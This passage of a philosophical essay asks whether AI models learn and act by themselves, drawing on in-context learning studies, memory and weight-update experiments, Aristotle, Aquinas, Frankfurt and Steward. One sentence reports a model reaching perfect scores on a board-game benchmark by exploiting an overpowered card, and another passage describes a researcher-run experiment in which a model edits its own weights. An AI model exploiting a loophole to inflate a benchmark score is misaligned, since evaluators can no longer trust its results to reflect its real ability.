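System M is a controller that switches between them. It uses a few internal signals, such as how wrong recent predictions were, how uncertain the system is, and (if it has a body) how much energy it has left, to control where the system directs its attention, whether it observes or acts, and when it replays old memories. Dupoux and colleagues say that in today's AI, research scientists, engineers and students do this job.

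They call this proposal a blueprint and report no experiments with it. They think fully autonomous learning of this kind is probably decades away.

### How much control does a learner need?

Nobody controls everything about their own learning, so the contrast between the child and the model is a matter of degree.

| Learner | Who or what chooses its experiences | Who or what decides when it acts or observes | Where its standard of success comes from |
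|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a conditioning experiment | The experimenter | The experimenter | Evolution, which made it want food |
| Pupil in a Latin class | The school | Mostly the teacher | Marks, and her own wishes |
| Toddler with a new toy | Her parents, then the toddler | The toddler | Evolved drives such as curiosity |
| Language model in training | The developers, although it also trains on its own attempts | The developers | The developers' loss functions and rewards |
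| Agent of the proposed design | The agent, in environments that people build | Its built-in controller | Internal signals, tuned to a measure of fitness that people write |

Conditioning experiments are evidence that learning doesn't require control over the training. The experimenter decides when the bell rings, whether food follows, and how many trials there are, but the dog is the one that learns to expect food. Likewise, the fact that engineers choose a model's data and objectives doesn't show that the model failed to learn.

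The toddler also has less control than she seems to. She looks at faces partly because evolution gave her a preference for them, which Dupoux and colleagues note is little more than a liking for a dark T shape on a white background. They want System M in their own design to be hardwired too, with fixed rules about when to explore, plan or act. Simulated evolution would find these rules, and people would write the measure of fitness and build the environments. So even their ideal autonomous learner would get its way of directing its learning from something else.

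Dupoux and colleagues could reply that what matters is where the control operates, not where it came from. The toddler's curiosity is in her head while she plays, and it responds to what she doesn't yet know, whereas a language model's curriculum is set by a team that may take months to change it. This difference matters in practice, because a system that can't tell when its knowledge is out of date won't look for better information. They connect this to the familiar engineering problem of systems failing unpredictably in conditions unlike their training data. They argue that more training data can't fully solve the problem, because real life keeps changing and always includes cases that nobody collected.

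So control over learning affects how well a system learns and how long it can keep learning without help, but it doesn't settle who learned. A better test is who can do the task afterwards. When an astronomer finds a moon, the astronomer knows about it and the telescope is unchanged. When Samuel's program improved, it could play better checkers than Samuel, who couldn't have matched it by reading its stored scores. If a team trains a model on Icelandic text, the model can then translate Icelandic, while most of the engineers still can't read it.

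This test can't show whether any learning took place, since a database also ends up containing things its makers don't know. But if we grant that training is learning, the trained network is the natural candidate for the learner. The engineers learned something different, which was how to train networks. One could also say that the company learned to translate Icelandic, in the way that firms learn to build aircraft, but the network could still have learned it too. "Outsourced" is therefore misleading, because the work the developers took over is closer to teaching and planning a course of study.

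### Sutton's squirrels

Richard Sutton doubts that learning is like teaching. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he said that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature, because animals are never given the correct action. An infant waves her hands and moves her eyes to see what happens, and nobody gives her a target for her eye movements. Sutton thinks learning is an active process, and that formal schooling is an exception on which nobody should base a theory. In his view, a language model learns from examples of what a person did in its situation, and it will never get such examples in normal life.

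Patel objected that children imitate adults, and that some skills are impossible to work out alone. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of hunting seals in the Arctic. This takes a long series of steps, including making bait and preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and each generation has to copy them from its elders. Sutton agreed, but called such learning a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning and prediction.

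If a young hunter learns by imitating her elders, then a learner can get its examples of correct behaviour from others. Sutton's claim may be true of squirrels, but it describes which kinds of learning are common in nature, and a rare kind of learning is still learning.

Rothschild replied to Sutton that brains may construct their own targets, and the dopamine evidence gives this some support. If he is right, a squirrel's brain does compare its outputs with targets that no teacher provides.

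The targets come from different places, however. A programmer gave the tripling machine its 6. The target for a language model's next word comes from text that somebody wrote for another purpose, and the target for a squirrel's prediction comes from what happens next in its life, partly as a result of what it just did. Sutton is right that when a model predicts fixed text, its prediction has no effect on which word comes next. But babies also learn a good deal from things they don't influence, including the language their parents speak. Dupoux and colleagues point out that between six and twelve months, babies get better at hearing the sounds of their native language and worse at hearing foreign ones.

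Sutton's criticism also applies less to the later stages of training, in which a model makes attempts and receives scores. The model does affect what it learns from in these stages, although the developers decide what earns a high score.

### Learning that has stopped

Even if a model learned during training, it may have stopped learning when its developers fixed its weights. Some people are in a partly similar position. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of both sides of Henry Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new events. He could hold a conversation, but he forgot it soon after it ended. He still spoke English and remembered much of his childhood.

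After 1953 he still knew the English he had learned, but he had lost most of his ability to add to what he knew. A model with fixed weights could likewise have learned everything it knows and now be unable to add to it. So even if deployed models learn nothing, that is no evidence against the claim that training was learning.

The comparison is inexact in several ways. Molaison could still learn some skills. When psychologists had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved from day to day, although he didn't remember having done it before. Practice changed him permanently, but it doesn't change a model whose weights stay fixed. A model can, however, keep the text of a whole book available during a conversation, while Molaison lost track of things as soon as his attention moved elsewhere. A deployed model is also usually a copy of the network that was trained, whereas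 Molaison was the same man who had learned English as a boy. Since he had an ordinary childhood, his case can't show whether a model learned by itself.

Deployed systems can now change in at least three ways: through the text they are processing, through notes they keep, and, in experimental systems, through updates to their weights.

### Learning from the prompt

Suppose a user writes that 2 becomes 6 and 5 becomes 15, and asks what 7 becomes. A good language model answers 21. If the examples had been 2 becoming 8 and 5 becoming 20, it would have answered 28. This is called in-context learning. The examples change the model's answer without changing its weights, and the model keeps no trace of the examples in a new conversation.

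A network's output depends on both its weights and its input, so its behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. As the model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each word, drawing on the lists for earlier words. By the time it reaches the question about 7, these numbers already reflect the examples. This can have the same effect as changing a weight. For example, a unit with a fixed weight of 3 outputs 15 when its input is 5. If earlier text changes that input to 7, the unit outputs 21, as it would have with an input of 5 and a weight of 4.2. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) call in-context learning *Learning without training*.

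*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes the process as two loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a wide range of tasks. In the inner loop, the finished model adapts to one task using the examples in its input. On this description, training has given the model an ability to pick up patterns, and the model uses that ability whenever someone gives it examples.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models can learn truly novel tasks from their input, so the examples can do more than remind a model of a task it already knew from training. But the models they tested had trouble fully overcoming preferences acquired in training. If somebody swapped the labels on a set of film reviews, so that "negative" meant praise, a model like these might keep reverting to the usual meaning.

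The computer scientist Adrian de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, ran a much larger test, based on a formal definition from computational learning theory. A learner has learned a task if its error rate on new cases is very likely to stay below some limit:

probability that (error on new cases ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the error we tolerate and δ is the risk we accept of exceeding it. De Wynter requires this to hold even when the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples, so a model shown short strings, for example, must also handle long ones. Weights aren't part of the definition, so in-context learning can satisfy it, but experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

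De Wynter gave four language models nine tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt, and collected at least 1.89 million predictions. Most of the tasks used strings of arbitrary symbols, so that the models would have to find the rule in the examples rather than rely on their knowledge of English. De Wynter deliberately made 5% of the labels wrong, so a model that had learned the rule would score about 95%. The table gives some of the results, and each language model score in it is the highest average across models.

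| Task | Language models | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 95% |
| Does this series of stack operations give this result? | 73% | 72% |
| Is the second string the first one reversed? | 61% | 72% |
| What is the final balance in the vending machine? | 16% | Not tested |

All but the last are yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50% on them. The models had therefore more or less learned to spot "abcabb" but had learned rather little about reversed strings. The conventional methods had an advantage because they trained on 2,000 examples.

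The models usually scored highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful people often associate with in-context learning. When de Wynter replaced the written instructions with random words, the models did badly at first but nearly caught up once they had enough examples. So they were getting the rule from the examples, as one would expect of a learner.

Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples. The average decline was slight, but it was steeper when the models wrote out their reasoning step by step. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one. That is a high standard, because the usual definition of learning requires success only on new cases from the same source as the examples. Plenty of human learning would fail the stricter version. For example, someone who learned to drive in Arizona may do badly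 on an icy road in Norway.

The scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. All four models tested were from 2023 and 2024, and de Wynter left out models trained to reason at length before answering, but predicted that they would do better.

Another objection is that in-context learning doesn't last, and Domjan's definition of learning requires an enduring change. But a man who memorises a hotel room number and forgets it after checking out still learned it. In-context learning is similar, except that deleting the text erases it completely and at once.

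### Keeping notes

A system can retain what it picks up for longer by saving a note at the end of one session, which software then adds to its input at the start of another. The weights still don't change, and the system uses the note through in-context learning in each new session. Products with some form of lasting memory were common by late 2026. Shivam, in *Chatbots to always-on AI*, describes OpenAI's Dots, agents that keep context across long projects, and Meta's Muse, which remembers details about a user and applies them to later tasks.

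A diary would have helped Molaison get to an appointment, but he would not have remembered making the appointment and would have had to read the entry afresh each time. Whether a model with a notebook learns depends partly on whether the notebook counts as part of the system. The network alone is unchanged, but the product people use, with its notebook, has changed lastingly because of what happened to it and may do better next time as a result.

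Whether such systems get better with practice is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, AI systems repeatedly play a complicated and fairly obscure board game, and can take notes between games. In July, Epoch AI reported in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) that there was little evidence of learning from experience, as the leading models showed no improvement over 30 games and scored far below expert humans. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. A player who finds an unbeatable trick has discovered something important about the game, but a high score alone doesn't show that practice led to the discovery.

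ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* reports more favourable results. Its agents work for a long time on realistic tasks that provide feedback, and their performance rises smoothly. The researchers also found that the speed of this learning had doubled about every three months across generations of models. The two results are compatible, because an agent may improve a great deal within one long task where it can see what is working and still be poor at writing notes that help it play a new game. Molaison's diary would have tested the second ability.

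### Changing the weights during use

Developers could keep training a model on the data it receives in use. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) defines as losing proficiency at old tasks while learning new ones. For example, if the tripling machine trains on a new example in which 2 becomes 8, it learns to quadruple but can no longer triple, because both skills need the same weight. A large network has far more weights, but its skills also share them.

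One approach lets some parts of a system change quickly and others slowly. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans + MIRAS*, presented a Google design that updates its core memory while it runs. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, then addressed what they see as a general failing of existing models, which can't move what they pick up in context into their long-term weights.

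Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains how the method works. While "awake", the model takes in new information and holds it in fast, short-term components. While "asleep", it accepts no input. It first transfers the new information into unused reserve weights, to avoid overwriting the old ones. Then it "dreams" by generating practice material that mixes different areas of its knowledge, filtering it, and training on what is left. When researchers had it learn several unfamiliar languages one after another, it lost almost none of its ability in the earlier ones, while models trained with standard methods forgot them.

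Google's method was still research when the company described it in October 2026, but it goes some way towards what Dupoux and colleagues want, because the system produces and filters some of its own training data. They had dismissed earlier methods of adapting during use as minor variations on a rigid system. People still set the rules for the system's training, much as evolution, in a sense, set the rules for human sleep.

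Another experiment gave a model more control over the change. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities gave a model access to its own 27 billion weights, along with graded answers to practice problems in mathematics. They switched off the usual training tools, so no gradient descent took place. The model had to work out an edit, test it by running itself up to 20 times, and then submit or withdraw it. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

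The gains did not accumulate, because each session began from the original weights. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. But in this experiment the network worked out the changes itself, in response to evidence about its mistakes. This weakens the objection that a network never does its own learning because a separate program always computes the changes.

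A model's learning can also be outsourced to another model. In a related experiment that month, researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit a much smaller model. It changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The small model had no more control over this than a language model has over ordinary training. In the Illinois experiment, people still chose the subject, supplied the problems and marked the answers, as a school does. But in five of eight sessions, the model tested its own edit and withdrew it.

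## Do even animals move themselves?

The model that edited its own weights began only when researchers gave it problems to work on. Most deployed language models likewise compute nothing until a message arrives. Many people take this as the clearest sign that a machine isn't the source of what it does, since a sleeping cat gets up when it feels like it. This contrast holds only if the cat really does start by itself, which philosophers have debated since Plato.

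In Plato's *Phaedrus* (1914 translation), Socrates says that self-motion is the essence of the soul. Something that gets its motion from elsewhere stops when the supply stops, but a self-mover never stops moving, so all other motion must begin with it. By his test, a body that "derives motion from without is soulless" and a body with its motion inside it has a soul. Yet in Plato's account even a living body only seems to move itself, because the soul inside moves it.

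The everyday objection to machines is close to Plato's test. Aristotle, Plato's student, agreed that self-motion is a mark of living things but denied that anything, even a soul, could move itself in Plato's sense.

### Stones, sticks and animals

In Book VIII of the *Physics*, Aristotle argues that there has always been motion. Animals look like a counterexample, because an animal can be still and then walk off without anything seeming to push it. If a motionless animal can do this, perhaps a motionless universe once did too. Coren points out that Aristotle thought this the most difficult objection to his view. Aristotle therefore had a reason, apart from anything he had observed about animals, to play down how much of their motion they originate.

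He begins by asking where different motions come from.

| Motion | What Aristotle takes to be its source |
|---|---|
| A duck walks up a bank | The duck |
| A stone flies upwards | The person who threw it |
| A stone falls | Whatever made it heavy, or whoever removed its support |

The falling stone was the hardest case for Aristotle, because nobody is pushing it and falling is what stones naturally do. He denies that it moves itself, for several reasons. Anything that can make itself walk can also make itself not walk, but a stone in mid-air can't stop itself. A stone is also the same stuff all the way through, so no part of it could act on another part. Aristotle concludes that the stone contains a source of being moved, but no source of moving anything. This lets him say that everything in motion is moved by something, either itself or something else.

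If a man pushes a stone with a stick, the stick moves the stone, the hand moves the stick and the man moves the hand. Aristotle credits the man more than the stick, because the man could have moved the stone without the stick, but the stick couldn't have moved it without him. He also argues that such a series can't go back forever, since without a first mover none of the later ones would move anything. It must begin with something that moves itself, or with something that moves other things without being moved.

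Nothing can move itself as an undivided whole. Someone who taught himself a geometry lesson, in the strictest sense, would have to know the lesson to teach it and not know it to learn it. A self-mover must therefore have one part that moves another. The two parts can't just move each other, because then neither would be the first source of the motion. If part A moves part B, and nothing moves A, the whole made up of A and B moves itself. If B also pushes a third thing, C, you can take C away and the rest will still move itself, but C won't move on its own.

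In Aristotle's view, a duck moves by one part acting on another. This makes it hard to argue that a computer doesn't really do anything because it is only one component acting on another. But having one part that acts on another isn't enough to make something a self-mover. If it were, a watch would be a self-mover, since its spring drives its gears.

Modern physics rejects one of Aristotle's premises. A puck sliding over perfectly smooth ice needs nothing to keep it going, and only a change in its motion requires a force. But physics is even less friendly to Plato's sort of self-mover than Aristotle was:

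total force from outside = mass × acceleration of the centre of mass

The pushes between a body's own parts cancel out, so they can't shift its centre of mass. When you start walking, the ground pushes you forward. Aristotle knew that animals need something outside themselves to push against. Klaus Corcilius explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) that Aristotle's examples include a mouse stuck in pitch and a boat that nobody, however strong, can set moving by pushing on it from inside. So if self-motion means motion without any outside force, no animal moves itself.

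### What gets the animal going

Aristotle argues that an animal that suddenly walks off was never completely still. Some part of its body is always moving, and its surroundings may cause that motion. They produce many motions in the body, some of which stir the animal's thought or appetite, and thought or appetite then moves the whole animal. In his example, a sleeping animal perceives nothing, yet something happening in its body eventually wakes it.

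He later goes further and says that animals move themselves with only one kind of motion, from place to place, and that even this is "not strictly originated by them". Growth and breathing go on without the animal causing them, and its food comes from outside.

Coren argues that Aristotle still thought an animal could move itself, even though much about whether and how it moves is not up to it. Coren compares a duck with a torn rag floating down the same creek. The rag goes where the water takes it. The duck depends on the water to hold it up, and on breathing and digestion that it doesn't control, but it can paddle against the current, climb onto a rock and quack. You can predict the rag's path from the current alone, but to predict the duck's you also need to know what it has noticed and what it wants.

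### Thirst and puppets

In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle compares an animal's movement to a conclusion drawn from two premises. Appetite supplies one premise ("I want to drink"), and perception or thought supplies the other ("this is drink"). The conclusion is the act of drinking, which follows at once unless something prevents it.

Corcilius divides the process into three stages. First, the animal perceives something it desires, and this act of perception is the unmoved mover. Perception then sets off desire, which Aristotle thought was partly a physical process of heating or chilling around the heart. Desire is a moved mover, because perception sets it off and it then moves the body. Finally, the animal moves towards the water or away from the wolf.

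In this account, a duck's movement toward water starts with its awareness of the water as something to drink, and that awareness is in the duck. The water is outside the duck, and the duck wouldn't have moved without it, but it doesn't count as the first mover because a bucket of water has no effect on a duck that hasn't noticed it or isn't thirsty.

Aristotle also compares animals to automatic puppets, in which a tiny movement releases levers that pull on twisted strings. An animal's bones are like the levers and its tendons like the strings. He also mentions a toy wagon that goes in a circle when a child pushes it straight ahead, because its wheels are different sizes. In each case, a small or simple push produces a complicated movement because of how the thing is built.

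Aristotle distinguishes animals from puppets by saying that a puppet's parts don't change in quality, whereas an animal's parts swell as they warm and shrink as they cool. He says perceptions and even thoughts can cause these changes, which is why people shudder at a mere idea. Taken literally, this doesn't separate animals from machines. Many older thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as it warms, which switches the furnace on or off. The strip changes in quality and turns that change into movement, much as Aristotle thought the region around the heart did.

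His better reason is that the change in an animal comes from perceiving something as pleasant or painful. He uses this to explain why some movements of an animal's body are not the animal's own. A man's heart may pound when he sees something frightening, whether or not he wants it to. In Corcilius's reconstruction, an involuntary movement passes through the animal's centre from the sense organs to another part, while a voluntary movement begins at the centre, because the animal perceives something and comes to desire it.

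Suppose a man sees a snake, his heart pounds, and he runs. Only the running is something he did. If Aristotle is right, this is because his own desire came between the trigger and the running, but not between the trigger and the pounding. The trigger's origin can't explain the difference, because the snake triggered both movements.

### Aquinas's three grades

Aristotle mostly treats self-motion as something a thing either has or lacks. Thomas Aquinas, in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation), ranks living things by how much of their activity comes from themselves. He distinguishes the execution of a movement from the form that guides it, which is roughly what gives the action its particular shape, and from the end it serves. When a dog chases a rabbit, the running is the execution, the dog's perception of the rabbit veering left is the form, and getting food is the end.

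Plants grow by their own activity, but they only carry out the growth, because nature has fixed both how they grow and what the growth is for. Animals also use their senses to acquire for themselves the form that guides their movement, and the better their senses are, the more fully they move themselves. Aquinas thought that shellfish had only touch and could do little more than open and close, so he put them barely above plants. An animal that can see prey in the distance can go after it, but even this animal doesn't choose its ends, because instinct supplies them. Human beings can set their own ends because they have reason and can understand how a means is related to an end.

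For Aquinas, being the source of one's own activity is a matter of degree, and even humans aren't fully the source of theirs. He says that nature gives us certain first principles that we can't doubt, and an ultimate end that we can't help wanting, which he elsewhere identifies as happiness. Something else therefore moves us in some respects, which is true of everything except God.

Aquinas's distinctions can also be applied to computers. In this table, engineers have trained the robot to pick parcels off a conveyor belt, and a user has asked the agent, a language model, to book a cheap flight to Lisbon.

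| System | Does it carry out the movement? | Does it acquire the guiding form by sensing? | Does it set its own ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Yes, once somebody winds it | No, the gears fix every movement | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, it switches the furnace | Barely, from one reading with two possible responses | No |
| Trained robot | Yes | Yes, from camera images of each parcel | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes, by using software tools | Yes, from messages, files and web pages | Only intermediate ones, such as comparing two airlines |

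By this reckoning the watch resembles a plant, the thermostat a shellfish, and the robot an animal with good eyesight. The agent is harder to place. It works out which steps would lead to a cheap flight, which at least looks like understanding how means are related to ends, but the user gave it the end. Humans didn't choose their ultimate end, happiness, either, but it is so general that they have to work out for themselves what it would consist of, and may spend their lives changing their minds. The agent's end, a cheap flight to Lisbon, leaves much less to decide.

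A follower of Aquinas would object that none of these systems belongs on the scale, because a machine has no inner principle of motion. The objection goes back to Book II of the *Physics*, where Aristotle contrasts natural things, such as animals and plants, with products of craft, such as beds and coats. If somebody buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, it would grow into a tree, not another bed. The wood has a tendency of its own, but a carpenter imposed the shape of the bed on it. Similarly, a watch spring uncoils because it is steel, but it tells the time only because a watchmaker put it to that use.

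Two of Aquinas's comparisons support this. He says people call a flowing stream "living water" because it looks as if it moves itself, although its motion comes from whatever produced it. In *Of God and His Creatures*, he also compares natural bodies that lack intelligence to an arrow, which heads for a target only because an archer aimed it. In his terms, a machine would be an instrument, which acts by the power of its user, as a saw does.

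The objection is strong against a watch, and it shows that scoring the same as a plant in a table doesn't make a machine a plant. It is less clear why it should settle the question for the robot. A saw doesn't find the plank, and an arrow can't follow a moving target, but the robot sees that a parcel has slipped and reaches for its new position. Aquinas himself ranks a dog above a plant because the dog acquires through its senses the form that guides its movement.

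The Thomist could reply that the robot doesn't really sense anything, or that it isn't one thing in the way a dog is. A dog's parts grow together and keep one another alive, while the robot's arm would be just as much an arm if it were taken off and put on a shelf. These may be good reasons to deny that the robot is alive, but they have little to do with triggers. Someone who relies on them has to explain why only a living thing could be the source of what it does.

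### Guidance

Babcock and McShea (2024) note in *Agency as Internal Control* that agency is often seen as a property of living systems, whose organisation gives them a special causal power over themselves. But since the 1970s, several philosophers have tried to explain, without mentioning souls or inner principles of motion, what it takes for a creature to act.

Philosophers usually start with the difference between what somebody does and what merely happens to them. One popular account, which Donald Davidson defended, is that an action is a movement with the right sort of mental cause, such as a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. This is close to Aristotle's example of the drink.

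Davidson himself noticed that a desire and a belief can cause a movement that isn't intentional. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused this, but his grip loosened involuntarily, much as a frightened man's heart pounds.

A related difficulty is that if a person's desires and beliefs cause their movement, the person seems to have nothing left to do. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, a modern dissertation in the Aristotelian tradition, calls this the problem of disappearing agents. The problem applies first to human beings, and it arises for anyone who explains a whole creature's action by what goes on in its parts. People often raise it against machines, saying that there is nobody inside, only processes.

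In 1978 Harry Frankfurt proposed an approach that *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents as an alternative to causal theories. He thought a movement is an action because the agent is guiding it as it happens, not because of what happened beforehand. Roughly, a movement is guided if something is ready to correct it when it goes off course, and it is an action if the agent does the guiding.

In Frankfurt's example, a driver is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and she may never touch the controls if she is happy with its speed and direction. She is still guiding the car, because she would brake or steer if she needed to. The climber, by contrast, isn't guiding his fingers as they slip.

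Frankfurt didn't think an animal needed advanced mental powers to move itself. A spider walking across the ground is moving its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider isn't moving them. Frankfurt said these cases differ in the same way as a person raising her arm and somebody else lifting it.

The spider on strings is a good model for a robot steered by joystick, because the operator guides every movement. It is a poor model for the parcel-picking robot, which corrects its own reach when a parcel slips, with no engineer guiding it.

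But a mechanism in a system can guide something without the system itself guiding it. Frankfurt points out that when the light fades, some mechanism in you widens your pupils. This adjustment is purposeful, but you don't control it. Perhaps all of a robot's corrections are like this. To find out, we would need to know what it takes for the whole robot, rather than a mechanism in it, to guide something, and Frankfurt doesn't fully answer that question even for people. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, argues that later versions of his theory have problems of their own.

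### Whole organisms and settling

Tyler Burge, in *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009), tries to say when a movement belongs to the whole creature. He looks for coordinated behaviour that comes from the organism's central capacities and serves the organism as a whole. An amoeba is doing something when it engulfs its food, but digesting the food is only a process inside it. Burge thinks this primitive kind of agency appears in organisms too simple to perceive or represent anything.

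His examples include *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature that swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs. Touch, chemicals, light or heat can trigger an electrical pulse in the cell that makes it swim backwards, before it turns and sets off forwards again (Brette, 2021). This is about as simple as an outside trigger gets, but the paramecium is still swimming rather than drifting like a speck of dust.

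Fulda similarly argues that bacteria need not be either mere automata or full-blown thinkers, because agency is an ability to respond to what the surroundings offer, and that doesn't require thought. He adds that bacteria are too adaptive to be "mere machines". Their adaptiveness may show that they aren't like clockwork, but it doesn't obviously show that they aren't machines that can adapt.

Burge's account is harder to satisfy than it looks. A paramecium needs food and can die, so its swimming can go well or badly for it. It is hard to find anything that goes well or badly for a parcel-picking robot, as opposed to its owner. But it is also hard to think of an observation that would show whether a movement belongs to the whole creature or only to a part of it, so two biologists could agree on every fact about a paramecium and still disagree about this.

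Helen Steward's *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) makes the strongest modern claim that animals move themselves. She argues that animals settle what happens, so that when a duck could paddle left or right, nothing fixes which it will do until the duck does it. This develops Aristotle's remark that whatever can make itself walk can also make itself not walk. For Steward, an agent must also have some point of view and at least simple mental states, such as wanting or trying.

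Her account implies that if the past and the laws of nature already determined that the duck would paddle left, the duck settled nothing. She concludes that if there are any agents, determinism is false. Ordinary computers would then seem to settle nothing, since running the same program twice from the same state with the same input gives the same result. Developers often have a language model choose its words partly at random, so that it answers the same prompt differently on different occasions, but this doesn't mean the model settles anything, since a coin toss may be unpredictable even though the coin settles nothing.

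Many philosophers would say that the duck can settle which way it goes even if its movement is determined. For them, it is enough that the outcome depends on what the duck perceives and wants, even if a perfect scientist could have predicted it. Steward's view also has the odd result that a discovery in physics could show that no duck has ever done anything. We don't yet know whether animals settle what they do in her stronger sense. If we accept the weaker sense, we can't dismiss machines just because they are predictable.

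### What a prompt shows

A duck that flies up at the sound of a gunshot is flying, and a waiter who goes to the kitchen because a customer ordered soup is walking there himself. The argument from triggers is that a language model responds only when prompted, so the person who wrote the prompt is the real source of what it does. This assumes, contrary to these examples, that behaviour set off by an outside event isn't the system's own. Aristotle suspected that some outside influence lies behind everything animals do, so if the assumption were true, there might be no self-movers anywhere.

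The assumption is also too strict about what counts as a source. Luca Ferrero, in *Action*, says it is uncontroversial that an action originates in its agent, in the sense that the agent has privileged and direct control over it. He adds that this control may be neither exclusive nor ultimate. The waiter doesn't have ultimate control over his trip to the kitchen, because he wouldn't have gone if nobody had ordered, but he controls how he gets there and walks round a chair if one is in the way.

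A language model's need for a prompt does show that it lacks something animals have. A duck left alone in a quiet pond will eventually get hungry and look for food, whereas a language model left without input will do nothing. The duck has sources of activity inside it, and they are connected to what it needs. If being a self-mover means having this kind of initiative, a model that only answers messages isn't one.

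This lack is easy to repair superficially, so it would be a mistake to make too much of it. An engineer could add a clock that sends the model the word "continue" once a minute. The system would then run without anybody prompting it, as a wound watch does, but hardly anyone would say the clock had turned it from a tool into the source of its own behaviour. The duck's hunger seems to matter because of how it is connected to the rest of the duck, not merely because it is inside the duck.

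A prompt is also often much more than a trigger. A gunshot contains no instructions about where the duck should fly, whereas a prompt may specify exactly what the model should produce. If a user asks a model to repeat a sentence word for word, the prompt explains almost everything about the output, and any competent model would give the same one, so the user can fairly be called the source of the words.

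But suppose the user writes only "find out why our website is slow". The agent might read the server's records, suspect the database, run a test that rules it out, and then trace the delay to oversized images. The prompt explains why the agent is looking at the website, but not why it gave up on the database, because the user had never heard of the test and didn't know how it would turn out. To explain that, we have to look at what the agent found and how it responded, just as we have to look at the duck as well as the creek to explain why the duck is swimming upstream.

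## Does needing outside power matter?

The agent that traced a slow website to its oversized images could have done nothing without electricity. Some people think this shows that it did not move itself. They argue that a self-mover must have the source of its motion inside it, but a computer gets its energy from a power station and stops when somebody unplugs it.

Animals also get their energy from outside. A duck gets its energy from pondweed, which got it from the sun, and a duck that can't find food will eventually stop moving. So anyone who argues that computers can't move themselves because they need outside power has to accept that ducks don't move themselves either, or explain why getting energy from a socket is different from getting it from food.

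Aristotle noticed that animals depend on food, but he still says that they move themselves. In the part of the *Physics* where he plays down how much of their motion animals originate, he says that they sleep while they digest their food, then wake and move themselves as it spreads through the body. He concludes that the first principle of this motion is "originally derived from outside". He is explaining why animals can't keep themselves moving continuously. He thinks only an unmoved first mover could cause continuous motion. Food is also closer to a trigger than to fuel in this passage, because it wakes the animal up.

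According to *Aristotle's Theory of Animal Agency and the Problem of Self-Motion* (2021), Aristotle counts animals as self-movers because they take in energy from their surroundings and redirect it for their own purposes, guided by how they perceive things. On this reading, what matters is what the animal does with the energy and whose purposes that serves, not where the energy came from.

### Supplying energy and controlling it

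A power company sends the same current to a kettle, a radio and a computer playing chess. The current doesn't explain why the computer moved its knight. If the company replaced its coal plant with a wind farm, the computer would make the same move, but it might not if somebody changed the program. Similarly, a duck needs food to swim, but its last meal usually doesn't explain why it swam to the left bank.

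A power station supplies a computer's energy without determining what the computer does. The energy argument is tempting because one thing often supplies both the energy and the direction. For example, when you slide a pen across a desk, your push provides the energy and determines where the pen goes.

Knowing who provides the energy for a movement does not always tell us who is acting. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde consider this test in *Defining Agency* (2009). It works well for distinguishing a cell that spends energy pumping ions through its membrane from one that swells and bursts because water seeps in. But it gives the wrong answer for a gliding bird, which is flying where it wants to go even though the wind does nearly all the work and the bird only makes small adjustments to its wings. Similarly, gravity pulls a diver and a man who has slipped off a cliff towards the sea in the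 same way, but only the diver is acting.

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a system that changes the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings. They write this as:

dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q

dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q

change in p = H(S), during a period T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its surroundings. In the first two lines, each changes in a way that depends on both, which is true of a rag in a creek as well as a duck. The third line adds the asymmetry, which is that the system's own state changes some of the conditions, p, for a while. The diver pushes off with his legs and enters free fall, where different forces determine what happens next. The bird changes the angle of its wings, and the same wind now carries it somewhere else.

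These equations have no term for who supplied the energy. Their weakness, as Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge, is that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable. A thermostat also seems to pass this test, since it changes the conditions in a room by switching on the furnace. Barandiaran and colleagues don't think passing is enough for agency. They give the example of a Parkinson's tremor, which comes from the person's own body but isn't an action, because it doesn't follow any of her goals or norms.

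### From the wall socket to dead flies

Machines get their energy in several ways, and some animals are in roughly similar positions. This weakens the objection that animals find their own food while machines depend on people for power.

| Machine | How it gets energy | Animal in a similar position |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | A continuous supply from a wall socket | An unborn baby, fed through the umbilical cord |
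| Drone | A battery that somebody charged | A newly hatched salmon, living on yolk from its mother |
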